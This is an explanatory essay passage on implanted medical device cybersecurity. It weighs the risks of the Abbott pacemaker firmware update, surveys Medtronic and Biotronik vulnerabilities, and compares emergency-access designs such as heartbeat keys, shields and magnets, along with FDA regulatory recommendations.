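The update could fail. The security company Sophos listed the failure rates in the FDA's notice, which were based on St. Jude's experience with earlier firmware updates. Multiplying each rate by 465,000, the number of American patients, gives the number of failures to expect if all of them had the update.

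| What could go wrong | Rate in earlier updates | Expected number among 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The update fails and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | about 749 |
| The pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| The pacemaker loses diagnostic data | none reported | none |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | about 14 |

The last row is alarming, but its figure of 14 is approximate, since 0.003% is rounded and anything from about 12 to 16 would fit it. It is also a count of devices rather than deaths. If a pacemaker failed, a patient whose heart mostly beats by itself might feel ill, while a patient who depends on every pulse could die. Abbott's medical advisers therefore recommended updating dependent patients' pacemakers where staff had temporary pacing ready and could replace the device if necessary.

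No patient was known to have been attacked. If, as a simplification, an attack would do as much harm as a complete failure and the update would certainly prevent it, then the update is worth installing only when the patient's chance of being attacked over the pacemaker's remaining life is greater than 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. Steven Zweibel, a heart rhythm specialist at Hartford Hospital in Connecticut, told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Fox Business, that the chance was one in a billion. If he was right, the expected number of attacks among all 465,000 patients was about 0.0005, and the update was some 30,000 times more likely to disable a pacemaker than to prevent an attack on one.

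But nobody had measured Zweibel's one in a billion. A standard rule gives a rough upper limit when there are no known victims. If an event has not happened to any of *n* people, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is 3 in 465,000, or about 0.0006%. That is well under the break-even point, which seems to support Zweibel, but the rule assumes that the events strike people independently, that the future will resemble the past, and that nobody has missed a case. Worn-out components roughly fit these assumptions, but attackers don't, since one person who works out a method can use it repeatedly, and years without an attack may end when someone publishes the software.

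The simple calculation also counts harm from a failed update and harm from an attack as equal, which makes updating look worse by comparison than it is. If an update fails, it does so in a clinic with someone trained to respond, whereas an attack could happen somewhere like a train, where there may be no trained help.

In 2018, William Maisel, Paulsen and colleagues, all at the FDA, wrote in *Striking the right balance when addressing cybersecurity vulnerabilities* that doctors cannot quantify cybersecurity risk in the way they are used to. Maisel had also helped to write the 2008 laboratory study. The group blamed the uneven response to the update partly on a misconception that the danger was only theoretical. That explanation is fair but incomplete, because doctors still have to weigh a risk they can quantify against one they cannot.

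### What doctors and patients chose

Many doctors based their decision on the number. Zweibel's hospital did not recommend the update, though it was willing to reconsider if evidence of hacking grew. The cardiology department at NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell also advised against it. John Mandrola, a heart specialist in Louisville, Kentucky, discussed the update only with patients who asked, and one of them was content to go without it.

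John Lando, a retired communications worker in New York State, chose to have his pacemaker updated. He thought a hacker was unlikely to pick him but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". The update took minutes, and his pacemaker worked normally afterwards.

The FDA could not order anyone to have the update. Suzanne Schwartz, one of its officials, called the vulnerabilities an "unacceptable" risk and warned doctors not to assume that hacking was too unlikely to matter. CISA's advisory was more neutral, basing the decision on the doctor's judgement and the patient's circumstances.

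By October 2017 the FDA had received at least 12 reports of pacemakers malfunctioning during the update. Several pacemakers had gone into backup mode, and some updates had not finished. No report mentioned serious harm. Abbott would not say how many patients had received the update, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from these reports.

According to *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*, only 25% of patients in a later study had the update at their next clinic visit. The rest left with the old firmware, even though the clinic could have replaced it. The researchers saw no pacing failures, which is reassuring but does not prove much about the 14 expected failures, because at a rate of 0.003% it would take more than 30,000 updates to expect even one.

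Fear of blame may partly explain the low uptake. A doctor whose update disables a pacemaker has visibly harmed a patient who was well that morning. If the doctor advises against the update and an attacker strikes years later, the connection between the advice and the harm is much weaker. Mandrola's approach also leaves patients who never hear of the update unable to weigh the risk for themselves.

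In April 2018 Abbott extended the update to 11 families of its implanted defibrillators, according to *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators* (Mulero, 2018). This time the FDA recommended it for all eligible patients. The update was much easier to recommend because it also addressed a known, potentially fatal defect. Some of the batteries could run down suddenly, which might leave the device unable to deliver a life-saving shock, and the new firmware made the device vibrate as a warning. For older devices that could not accept the update, doctors could switch off the radio, as Cheney's doctors had done.

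### Why Medtronic cut one link and kept another

Later in 2018 Medtronic, Abbott's competitor, shut off the internet link that its CareLink programmers used to download new software. Menon explains that the programmers did not verify the secure connection before downloading, so an outsider might have been able to change how they worked. This would be worse than a single forged command, because doctors use the same programmer on many patients.

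Medtronic blocked the programmers from its own update network, a change the FDA approved on 5 October 2018. A company representative could still bring new software on a USB stick. Visiting each clinic takes time, and a USB stick can also carry malicious software. But someone who tampered with the stick could reach the programmers only one at a time, as the representative does.

In March 2019 the FDA announced a more basic weakness. The radio link between Medtronic's implanted defibrillators, programmers and home monitors had no encryption, authentication or authorization, so someone could intercept its signals or interfere with them. The FDA still told patients and doctors to keep using the devices as intended, including the home monitors. It also told patients to accept monitors only from their healthcare provider, and clinics to keep their programmers on secure, well-managed networks.

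The two decisions are consistent because the alternatives differed. Clinics that lost internet updates still got updates, only later. A patient who unplugged a home monitor would lose early warnings and need more clinic visits, and an attacker could still try to reach the implant by radio. The FDA's advice therefore depends on home monitoring doing some good, and trials disagree on whether it does. IN-TIME, for example, found a benefit, but REM-HF did not. The case for staying connected is weaker for a clinic that rarely looks at the data.

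### Insulin pumps that no update could repair

The FDA was stricter about insulin pumps. In June 2019 it warned that an unauthorised person could change the settings of certain Medtronic MiniMed pumps to deliver too much or too little insulin. No update could fix the weakness, so Medtronic recalled 11 models and the FDA recommended that patients switch to better-protected ones. Until the replacements arrived, the FDA advised patients to keep the pump and any connected devices within their control, keep the pump's serial number private, and check their blood sugar regularly.

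Replacing a pump is inconvenient, but it doesn't require surgery, so it is easier to be strict about the pump's security. This probably explains much of the difference from the Abbott pacemakers, where removing the device would have been more dangerous than leaving it in.

A second warning, in September 2022, concerned the MiniMed 600 series. An attacker could again have caused a wrong dose, but only from nearby and while the user was pairing the pump with another part of the system. Pairing is brief, and users can reduce the risk by choosing where to do it. Medtronic sent users instructions and did not replace the pumps.

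### New flaws in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Medtronic disclosed flaws that an outside researcher had found in its MyCareLink home monitors. It had already begun to send out security updates, and it released the last of them in May 2026, according to Medtronic (2025). CISA passed on Medtronic's recommendation that doctors continue to prescribe the monitors and that patients keep them plugged in, advice that had hardly changed since 2019. The reason was that the updates arrive automatically over the internet, so a patient who unplugged the monitor for fear of hackers would not have received them.

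In Norway, Marie Moe, a security researcher who depends on a pacemaker, has been studying devices from the German manufacturer Biotronik since 2015. Her project had produced four master's theses by 2020, according to SINTEF's *Security testing of the pacemaker ecosystem* (2020). Before publishing results that year, the researchers withheld them for 12 months so that Biotronik could respond. One thesis reported weaknesses in a Biotronik device for programming pacemakers, and the company replied that it had distributed that model only between 2001 and 2012.

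Two more students, Shayan Alinejad and Kristian Karlsen, then examined a pacemaker that had once been implanted in Moe. Jørgenrud (2026), in *Hacket pacemaker*, reports that they got around the limits in the manufacturer's software, took control of the firmware and could run any code on it. The underlying weakness, according to Laskov (2026) in *Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker*, was that the pacemaker had no authentication or authorization for changes to its settings or firmware. Anyone who could communicate with it could therefore change them, although the attacks that the researchers demonstrated worked only from close by.

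This is more serious than the 2008 result in one respect. Halperin and colleagues could misuse only the functions that the defibrillator already had, but someone who can replace the firmware is not limited to those. The finding covers one older pacemaker and does not show that Biotronik's current models have the same weakness. But old models matter more in medicine than in most industries, because patients can't reasonably be expected to have an operation every time security improves.

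### Has an attacker ever harmed a patient?

No such case is publicly known. The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page lists the agency's alerts from 2013 to January 2025 and states that the FDA knows of no injury or death from a cybersecurity incident in any of these cases, and of no one deliberately targeting a particular device in clinical use. Menon counts 18 alerts and rates 17 of the weaknesses as highly severe, based on how much harm an attacker could do. These were weaknesses that someone could have exploited, although her title calls them breaches.

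The FDA can only count what people report. Heart patients collapse for many reasons, and a doctor who finds a drained battery or a strange setting will probably suspect a fault first. A few attacks could therefore have gone unrecognised, though a large number would be harder to miss because clinics follow these patients closely. Maisel and colleagues point out that malware has infected and disabled some other medical devices, and they cite WannaCry, malicious software that spread through hospital networks around the world in 2017.

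Faults, by contrast, have hurt many patients. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps, which can raise a blockage alarm when nothing is blocked. The pump then stops delivering insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. As of 28 October, the manufacturer had counted 1,248 serious injuries associated with the problem and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). These wrongful stops involved no attacker. The pump's designers had treated stopping as the safe response to a suspected blockage, but it is safe only if the user is awake and able to restart the insulin.

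## How can a rescuer get in when an attacker must not?

A patient with an implanted defibrillator arrives unconscious at a hospital far from home and needs an emergency operation. Staff first have to deactivate the defibrillator because it might otherwise shock the patient unintentionally during surgery, as Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010) explain in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*. If the implant requires a password that only the patient's own clinic knows, the staff can't deactivate it. Removing the password requirement would solve that problem but would also let an attacker control the implant.

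Locking out a rescuer or letting in an attacker could kill someone. Gollakota, Hassanieh and colleagues (2011), in *They Can Hear Your Heartbeats*, warn that being unable to adjust or disable an implant in an emergency could be fatal. Denning and colleagues cite cases of attackers hurting ill strangers through other technology. In November 2007 and March 2008, people put animated images on epilepsy support websites, causing some visitors pain and seizures.

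Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008) had already described this conflict between security and safety in *Security and Privacy for Implantable Medical Devices*. Researchers have since proposed many ways around it, mostly as prototypes or paper designs. Hospitals have long used a cruder method, holding a magnet over the implant, which needs no credential.

### Passwords and keys

The most familiar solution is to give every implant a secret key and every legitimate programming device a copy. In *Balancing Security and Utility in Medical Devices?*, Rostami, Burleson and colleagues (2013) consider this impractical because medical staff all over the world would need valid keys, and a single stolen programming device could give an attacker the keys to many implants.

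Websites avoid this problem with certificates, in which a trusted authority vouches for each site's identity. An authority could vouch for clinical programmers in the same way, so that an implant could accept a programmer from an unfamiliar hospital. But someone would have to run this system for every clinic in the world and keep every programmer's private key safe. According to the review, it is doubtful that this is feasible, and even the web's certificates have sometimes proved untrustworthy. DigiNotar, a company that issued them, filed for bankruptcy in 2011 after a hack.

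Park's design keeps long-term keys out of implant programmers, so someone who steals a programmer doesn't get them. A doctor inserts a smart card into the programmer, and a hospital server checks the card and issues a temporary key. Reading the implant's data and changing its settings require different keys. To change a setting, the doctor must send the server the patient's data and the intended treatment, with a digital signature. The server stores this record and returns a key that works only for that change. Because the record is signed, a doctor who makes a harmful change can't credibly deny it later.

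The server does little for an unconscious patient far from home, though, because the emergency team's hospital does not have the implant's key. Denning, Kramer and colleagues (2014), in *CPS*, mention a central password database, perhaps run by the manufacturer. The emergency team would then need a working connection, and whoever ran the database would have to quickly distinguish doctors from impostors. The database would also be a very attractive target for attackers.

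Patients could instead carry the key on their bodies. One proposal is to engrave the password on the back of a medical alert bracelet, and another is to tattoo it on the skin as a barcode, in ordinary ink or in ink visible only under ultraviolet light. An accident can destroy a bracelet or damage a tattoo just when a rescuer needs it, and a tattooed password is hard to change. *Finger-to-Heart(F2H)* proposes that doctors scan the patient's fingertip. The fingerprint is always available, even when the patient is unconscious. But people leave fingerprints on things they touch and can't replace them if someone makes a copy.

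### Access for whoever is beside the patient

Another group of designs grants access based on where the person is instead of who they are. Rostami, Juels and Koushanfar (2013) argue in *Heart-to-Heart (H2H)* that "physical access to a patient means the ability to harm or cure". An attacker within reach has simpler ways to harm the patient, and a rescuer has to be within reach anyway.

An implant can check that a device is nearby by sending a secret key that can only be picked up at close range. The 2008 laboratory study of a defibrillator included a small sounder that could transmit a 128-bit key in 0.4 seconds. But the sounder would have to sit about a centimetre under the skin, which is too shallow for a defibrillator, and nobody had properly studied how far away an eavesdropper could hear it. Other researchers considered sending the key through the body as a weak electric current. At their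 lower estimate of 0.469 bits per hour, a 128-bit key would take more than 11 days to send.

In a distance check, the implant sends a challenge and times the reply. Because the signal's speed is limited, a quick reply must come from nearby. Ultrasound makes the timing easier because sound is much slower than radio. However, the ultrasound design that the review discusses needs radio shielding inside the implant and typically uses more power than radio. Researchers have also repeatedly found flaws in the security arguments for distance checks.

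H2H gives a programmer access to the implant only while the programmer is touching the patient. The programmer records the patient's heartbeat through electrodes on the skin while the implant records it from inside. The time between beats varies slightly and unpredictably, so two devices measuring the same heart at the same moment get nearly the same numbers, while an outsider has to guess them. The implant accepts the programmer if the two readings are close enough.

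An implant that required an exact match would reject a genuine rescuer about nine times out of ten. H2H takes four random bits from each interval between heartbeats, and the two devices disagree on these bits in about 0.9%, 1.8%, 3.9% and 8.0% of cases. The chance that they agree on all four is 0.991 × 0.982 × 0.961 × 0.920, or about 0.86. H2H uses 15 intervals, so the chance of complete agreement is 0.86 to the power of 15, or about 10%.

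But a genuine programmer gets only about 2 of the 60 bits wrong on average, and a guesser about 30, so the two are easy to tell apart. H2H also gives more weight to errors in the bits that genuine programmers rarely misread. Its designers set the threshold so that a genuine programmer fails once in 10,000 attempts, and calculated that a guess would then succeed about 2.7 times in a billion. The reading takes 11 to 15 seconds.

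These figures come from a statistical model. The researchers could not take readings from implants, so they compared recordings from electrodes at different places on the skin, using databases that covered 587 people. They also built a working prototype, but out of circuit boards. They expected a genuine programmer to fail twice in a row only once in 100 million attempts, but that is true only if the failures are independent, and a loose electrode could spoil both attempts.

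If the heart's signal goes flat or loses its randomness, H2H lets in any programmer. This is sensible because delay is much more dangerous than an attacker to a patient in that condition. The implant would still have to recognise the condition correctly. A heart driven by a pacemaker at a fixed rate also beats very regularly, and this may not be an emergency.

Rushanan, Foo Kune and colleagues point out in *An Evaluation of ECG use in Cryptography for Implantable Medical Devices* that such protocols assume nobody can measure the intervals without touching the patient. H2H's designers tested this by filming four people's faces from half a metre away, since skin colour changes slightly with each beat, and did hardly better than guessing. But a test with four people and one camera can't rule out better methods. In *On the difficulty of using patient's physiological signals in cryptographic protocols*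 (2019), Marin, Argones Rúa and colleagues reviewed successful remote measurements of various body signals and found serious weaknesses in H2H's design and implementation. They also described how different mathematical tools could make the approach secure. The review *Heart-Based Biometric Protocols* (2022) traces proposals for heartbeat protocols back to 2003.

Requiring touch is a good way to check that someone is present, but it reveals much less about their intentions. The argument that someone close enough to touch a patient could hurt them anyway is also weaker than it sounds, because an attack by touch can be harder to detect. A stabbing is obvious, and the attacker may be caught, but someone who leans against a patient on a crowded train for 15 seconds might change a setting that does harm days later, when nobody would connect the two. Denning, Borning and colleagues reply that patients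 would probably notice prolonged contact, but an unconscious or sleeping patient would not.

### A guard that the rescuer can take off

Gollakota and colleagues designed a "shield" to control access to an implant. It is a small radio that the patient wears near the implant, for example as a necklace. Authorised programmers exchange encrypted messages with the shield, which passes them on. If anyone else sends the implant a command, the shield transmits noise over it so that the implant can't decode it. In an emergency, staff remove the shield or switch it off, and the implant accepts any programmer again.

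The shield can protect people who already have an implant, without surgery. It also keeps security software out of the implant, where a mistake could lead to a recall and another operation.

The researchers tested a prototype on two commercial heart implants from Medtronic, with no patients present. When the attacker's transmitter was only as strong as the shield's, the implants ignored its commands even from 20 centimetres away. Against a transmitter 100 times as strong, the shield cut the range of a successful attack from 27 metres to less than 5, and the attacker needed a clear line of sight. The shield also detected all of these stronger transmissions and raised an alarm, so a patient could at least move away or call for help.

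Losing the shield leaves a patient's device open to everyone, including a rescuer, whereas losing a password bracelet in a car crash may leave a rescuer unable to help. For most patients the shield's way of failing is clearly better, since they are far more likely to have a medical emergency than to meet an attacker. But the shield works only while the patient remembers to wear it and its battery has charge, and an attacker close enough to pull it off can defeat it. The noise it transmits can also disturb other radio equipment and may be illegal, so the researchers advise anyone who wants to use the technology to consult a lawyer.

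### Letting people in and checking afterwards

Break-glass access skips the normal checks in an emergency and records the event for later review. It works best among staff whom a hospital can identify and discipline, because they know they will have to explain why they used it. The review comes too late to undo harm such as an electric shock. Duguma, You and colleagues (2021), in *Can Formal Security Verification Really Be Optional?*, warn that access logs alone cannot withstand an active attacker.

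Break-glass access also brings back the problem of identity. If the emergency route requires proof of identity, a doctor from another hospital may again have none. Without that requirement, the log records only that somebody got in. A log is therefore most useful alongside another limit, such as a requirement to touch the patient or a restriction on what the emergency route can do. For example, the route could let a surgeon pause the shocks but not replace the firmware, which is not urgent.

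An implant could also open itself when it senses an emergency. The rescuer would not have to find a bracelet or remove a shield, but someone would have to define in advance what counts as an emergency. Too narrow a definition would keep doctors out during a crisis that does not show in the heart signal, and too broad a definition would open the implant to strangers whenever the patient had a harmless irregular rhythm.

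### What patients thought of the locks

Denning, Borning and colleagues interviewed 13 people with heart implants, whose average age was about 68, and showed them mock-ups of eight security systems. Five were the bracelet, both tattoos, an implant that allows open access in an emergency, and a device that would give medical staff access from close by. The other three were versions of a wristband that works much like the shield, since the implant accepts any programmer once the patient takes the wristband off.

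The researchers had reservations about showing patients the tattoos, which might remind them of the numbers tattooed on concentration camp prisoners. They included the tattoos because computer security experts kept suggesting them. Patients did care about such historical associations and their self-image, as well as safety and security. They disliked some systems that would have worked technically, which is also a security problem because a system can't protect patients who refuse to wear it.

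Since patients wanted different things, the study recommends offering several systems. It first discards any design that too many participants dislike, then selects a set in which most participants like at least one. This respects patients' choices, but it may complicate a rescue, because emergency staff would have to work out which system an unconscious patient had chosen and carry the equipment for each.

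Thirteen people's reactions to mock-ups cannot show how patients in general would choose, or whether they would still wear a wristband after a year. Patients also don't have to operate the lock in an emergency, so Denning, Kramer and colleagues held workshops with 24 people from the medical field and asked how different systems would affect their ability to care for patients. Only one was an emergency physician, so the group most likely to treat an unconscious stranger was barely represented.

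### Flaws in the published protocols

Even an access method that suits patients and doctors can have security flaws. Duguma and colleagues examined seven protocols, the fixed sequences of messages that medical devices and their users exchange to identify each other. They listed what each side knows at the start and what it should be able to conclude by the end, such as that a key is new and that the right partner has it. They then tried to derive those conclusions using strict logical rules. They also checked six of the protocols with AVISPA, a set of programs that automatically looks for security flaws.

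Three protocols passed, and the other four had flaws or needed extra assumptions. One of those four has an emergency mode. Its designers had checked the protocol with AVISPA and reported that it was safe, but the logical analysis found that both its normal and emergency modes assumed certain messages were fresh. An implant has to be able to verify that a message is fresh, or it might accept a recording of an old one.

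Only two of the seven protocols offer emergency access, and only one of those passed. None of them has a way to replace a stolen key. The protocol that Duguma and colleagues rate best overall needs only about 4 milliseconds of computation, against 261 for the one that passed and has emergency access, but it has no emergency access. For a patient who collapses away from home, the slower protocol would be better, because a quarter of a second makes no difference to a rescuer. The extra computation does use some of the implant's battery.

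In a 2013 review, Rostami and colleagues found flaws in two heartbeat protocols. OPFKA's designers had claimed that breaking its key would be as hard as guessing 120 bits, but for one proposed version the figure was probably about 58. Each lost bit halves the work, and a public project had already cracked a 64-bit key in 2002. The strength of the other protocol, IMDGuard, fell from 129 bits to 86, which was still too many to guess but revealed a serious design mistake.

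OPFKA also let an attacker try repeatedly. The review suggests that after a failed attempt the implant should refuse connections until it has collected new heartbeats, but notes that this could cause delays and let an attacker deny access to others. An attacker who failed on purpose, over and over, might delay a rescuer. Formal analysis can catch many mistakes in the messages, but it can't prove that a patient will survive the wait or that nobody can read a heartbeat from across the room.

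### Why a magnet needs no password

A magnet over the implant avoids most of these difficulties. It makes most pacemakers pace at a fixed rate and ignore the heart's own signals, which helps if electrical noise during surgery would otherwise cause the pacemaker to withhold pulses. Most defibrillators stop responding to fast rhythms, so they give no shocks, but they generally keep pacing a slow heart as before. This may be all a surgeon needs when an unconscious patient requires an operation.

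The effect normally ends when someone removes the magnet. A sensor in the implant detects whether a strong magnetic field is present, and the magnet does not change the stored settings. Designers have not always chosen this behavior. With some older defibrillators, a magnet left in place long enough could leave the shocks off after its removal.

The magnet can't replace the other designs. A doctor can't use it to find out what is wrong with the patient, set a new pacing rate or strengthen a shock. Its effect also varies between implant models, and doctors can program some implants to ignore it.

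Because the magnet response needs no credential, it can also happen by accident. In 2021 Greenberg, Altawil and Singh reported in *Heart Rhythm* that an iPhone 12, which contains magnets for wireless charging, suspended a patient's defibrillator when held over the chest. Nadeem and colleagues then reported in the *Journal of the American Heart Association* that the iPhone 12 Pro Max triggered the magnet response in all three patients they tested and in 8 of 11 implants tested outside the body.

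These small studies show that a phone can trigger the response at very short range, but they don't measure how often this happens in daily life. They do reveal a weakness in relying on the effect to end when the magnet is removed. A surgeon knows the magnet is there and removes it after the operation, but a patient with a phone in a breast pocket may not know that the defibrillator is off. If a dangerous rhythm began while the phone was there, the defibrillator would not deliver a shock. The FDA considered the risk to patients low and advised them to keep such phones about 15 centimetres from their implants. Requiring a password would have prevented phones from triggering the response, but it would also have prevented surgeons from doing so with a magnet.

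Poland's radio-stop signal likewise needed no credential and typically caused only a short delay, but it worked from a distance, so one sender could halt many trains. Someone with a magnet has to stand beside the patient and can affect only that patient. New settings or firmware stay in the implant after the sender has left, so changing them should require more than being nearby. A simple stop can stay open to everyone if it works only at close range and its effect is small and ends on its own. A stop button on a robot's body could meet these conditions if the robot is safe standing still.

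## Which designs have medical regulators accepted?

Medical regulators have let heart implants send data to distant clinics for more than two decades. Since about 2017 they have also let specialists remotely change the settings of a few other kinds of implant, mostly ones where a wrong setting is less immediately dangerous than in a pacemaker. The best documented of these products relies on encryption, a patient-held controller, and saved settings that return if the connection drops. It does not use tattooed passwords or heartbeat keys.

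Regulators authorise individual products rather than general designs. The FDA lets manufacturers choose security methods if they can show with evidence that the device is reasonably safe. It also publishes detailed recommendations, which show what kinds of protection it considers sound.

### What is law and what is advice

The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2014) warned manufacturers that security controls "should not unreasonably hinder access" to a device meant for use in an emergency. It advised them to weigh security against ease of use in the device's intended setting, and to justify the controls they chose.

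The warning left the manufacturer to decide what "unreasonably" meant. It also fits an ambulance's defibrillator better than an implanted one, because an ambulance crew uses its defibrillator only in emergencies. An implant works every day, and its security gets in the way only when a doctor without the right credentials has to change its settings.

Congress later made security a legal duty through Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code), which took effect on 29 March 2023. A manufacturer that applies to sell a "cyber device" must give the FDA a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities after sale. It must also maintain processes that provide a reasonable assurance of security, and release updates for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle and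 for critical ones as soon as possible.

Section 524B has no rule about passwords, proximity or emergency access. It requires manufacturers to make updates available but doesn't oblige anyone to install them. Doctors and patients can leave old firmware in place, as most did at the first clinic visit after Abbott released its pacemaker update.

The FDA interprets "cyber device" broadly in its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). The law covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable. The FDA counts a device as able to connect if it has Bluetooth, a USB port for servicing, or the magnetic link that some implants use to communicate with an external programmer. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the law by saying it never intended the device to go online.

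Older devices are a larger gap. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the law does not apply to applications that manufacturers submitted before 29 March 2023. It covers an older device only if the manufacturer makes a change that needs a new review. Patients keep implants for years, so well into the 2030s some will probably still have devices that never had to meet these requirements.

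The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* replaced the agency's 2014 guidance in September 2023. The agency revised it in June 2025 and issued the current version on 3 February 2026, the day after new quality rules for manufacturers took effect. All these documents are recommendations, even where they use the word "should", so a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law.

Ignoring a recommendation can still keep a product off the market. FDA gives the example of alarm software for hospital nursing stations that lacks the encryption needed against a recently identified threat. The agency may ask for more test data. If the data are inadequate, it would probably find the software not equivalent to the older product the manufacturer compared it with, and reject the application.

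The 2026 recommendations omit the 2014 warning about emergencies but keep its principle in more general terms. The FDA advises manufacturers to assess safety and security separately and to check that a measure against one kind of risk does not create a new risk of the other kind. For example, a password added for security would create a safety risk if it kept out an emergency team. The FDA also lists availability, meaning that a device is usable when needed, among its five security objectives. But a manufacturer could follow all this advice without considering a doctor at an unfamiliar hospital, so dropping the explicit warning was probably a mistake.

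### Who may give a command

The FDA recommends that the device itself check who sent a command, since an attacker could take over or bypass a home monitor that did the checking. The check should also be cryptographic, because some devices recognise a legitimate programmer only by the way it communicates, and anyone who works out that pattern can imitate it.

Where a command from an unauthenticated sender could cause harm, the FDA recommends an additional signal of intent that requires a physical action, because even strong cryptography fails once someone steals the key. Its example is a momentary switch, which works only while someone presses it. A remote attacker with a stolen key cannot press the switch. The same requirement would make a remote stop useless for a robot with nobody nearby, so it suits dangerous changes to settings better than stop commands.

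An implant can also use short-range radio to distinguish a clinical programmer from a home monitor. The FDA describes a programmer that uses near-field communication, the very short-range radio technology in contactless bank cards. The implant could give this programmer higher privileges because a home monitor's ordinary radio physically cannot produce the same signal. An attacker who replaced all the software on the monitor could still read the implant's data but could not gain the programmer's privileges.

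This is the closest the FDA's recommendations come to the research designs that rely on touch. The agency generally prefers cryptographic checks and expects a manufacturer that relies on other evidence to support the choice with a risk assessment and security tests. A manufacturer can therefore use short range to justify some privileges, but it has to make that case for its own device.

The FDA also recommends least privilege, which means giving each user and each part of the system only the access needed for its task. Someone who steals a patient's login should not be able to change a drug dose or run the manufacturer's maintenance routines. Without these limits, an attacker could do as much harm through the least protected account as through the most powerful one, and patients are unlikely to guard a phone as carefully as a hospital guards its device programmers.

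Devices should also deny by default, refusing any connection or action that their designers have not expressly allowed. Otherwise a forgotten service port or a leftover test function can become a backdoor. The rule leaves room for emergency access, because designers can expressly allow a narrow emergency function, such as the response to a magnet, and deny everything else. An implant that accepts any programmer once the patient takes off a protective shield is much harder to reconcile with the rule.

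### Recordings, shared keys and false updates

The FDA recommends protecting against replayed messages, for example with a number that the devices use only once. Without this protection, a pacemaker might carry out a recording of a doctor's old command.

Breaking into one device should never reveal the keys to others. The FDA advises against storing a master key on devices, and against using a serial number as a key or part of one. Patients may disclose serial numbers when they ask for information about their devices, and recall notices may list them. Unitree's shared Bluetooth key caused the failure this recommendation is meant to prevent.

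Giving each implant its own key makes emergency treatment harder, though. The FDA advises against a key that works for every implant, which would be the simplest way to give all emergency departments access. A manufacturer that follows this advice needs another way to give access to doctors who don't have the patient's key, such as a very short-range link or a magnet.

Software updates need strong protection because an update can replace every other defence. A device should install an update only if it carries valid cryptographic proof, such as the manufacturer's digital signature, that it is genuine and unaltered. Error-detecting codes that catch accidental damage are not enough, because an attacker can alter the software and calculate a new code to match.

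The signature should also cover the version number. Otherwise an attacker could install a genuine but outdated version and exploit a flaw that the manufacturer had already fixed. Sometimes a device must go back to an older version because the new one is unsafe. For those cases, the FDA suggests that the manufacturer sign a separate authorisation for the downgrade and that the device record it.

The manufacturer also has to consider the whole route an update takes. The FDA's example is software that travels from a manufacturer's server to a programmer in a heart clinic, partly over networks the manufacturer doesn't control. The agency recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, block or replay messages. Under that assumption, the programmer shouldn't accept an update merely because it arrived through the usual connection.

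### What happens when a defence fails

Some attacks will succeed, and without good records a clinic may mistake one for a fault. The FDA recommends that devices log events such as login attempts and settings changes, and that the system store these logs outside the device for investigators to use later. The logs could help them tell whether a strange setting came from a stolen login, a software error or a doctor's mistake.

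The FDA advises manufacturers to weigh the benefits and risks before they let a security event affect a device's normal operation. It does not recommend that a device automatically shut down when it detects an attack. This is wise, because if a pacemaker stopped pacing whenever it detected an attack, an attacker could easily stop it by triggering the detection.

The FDA also recommends that designers of medical devices specify how well each part of the system can work alone when communication fails, even for a long time, so that a network failure or deliberate interference doesn't end a patient's treatment. A pacemaker meets this recommendation easily because it needs no connection to pace the heart. The recommendation is harder to meet for an alarm system that sends every warning over the hospital network.

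Connected devices can also fail together, so the FDA recommends that manufacturers include a "multi-patient harm view" in their applications, with diagrams and text that explain how the system would resist or respond to an attack on many patients. Its example is a network of bedside monitors that all restart at once. A nurse can briefly watch one patient while a monitor restarts, but there may not be enough staff to watch every patient at the same time.

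The danger to each patient therefore depends partly on how many other patients are affected, and assessing a single monitor would not reveal this. Baidu's customer service had a similar problem in Wuhan.

### Reading from far away, writing from nearby

The older authorised systems for heart implants let clinics read data remotely but change settings only from nearby, and remote reprogramming became possible only much later. *Clinical experience with remote programming of cardiac implantable electronic devices* dates the first American approval of a remote monitoring system, made by Biotronik, to 2000. The Japanese Heart Rhythm Society's *Expert Consensus Statement* instead gives 2002 for both the United States and the European Union, and 2008 for Japan.

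In 2019, reprogramming any heart implant still required a trained person at the bedside with a programming device, according to *Remote Control of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*. The paper argued that if people on Earth can control a robot on Mars, a doctor can probably control a pacemaker remotely. It was right about the technology, but a faulty command to a pacemaker can endanger a patient, a risk that doesn't arise with a robot on Mars.

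In the experiments that followed, the specialist worked remotely, but the programmer stayed next to the patient. In *Remote-control Interrogation, Testing, and Reprogramming of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (2023), Kloosterman, Rosman and colleagues sent a technician to patients' homes with a programmer and a video tablet. The technician entered a key for the session, and a doctor elsewhere then controlled the programmer over a mobile connection. The researchers judged this feasible, safe and effective.

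*Realtime Remote Programming in Patients Carrying Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* describes an emergency system that had no official approval at the time. A physician stayed beside the patient throughout, and on-site staff switched on the programmer and held its wand over the implant. According to the study, the main remaining concerns are patient safety and cybersecurity rather than the technology.

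In both arrangements, the implant still took commands from a programmer close to the body, so it needed no new connection. The new attack surface was the programmer's internet connection. An attacker who broke into it could reach the patient only during a session, when a technician or doctor was in the room and could intervene. This is much less risky than permanently connecting the implant to the internet, but every session requires a trained visitor.

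### Implants that a distant specialist can adjust

Hearing implants were among the first implants the FDA allowed to be programmed remotely. On 17 November 2017 it approved a remote feature for the Nucleus cochlear implant system, according to Clinical Informatics News' *FDA Approves Telemedicine Programming For Cochlear Implants* (2017). Audiologists could adjust the system over a telemedicine link, but only for patients who had used their sound processor for six months and were comfortable with the programming process. Such patients can presumably tell quickly when a new setting sounds wrong, which is a useful safeguard.

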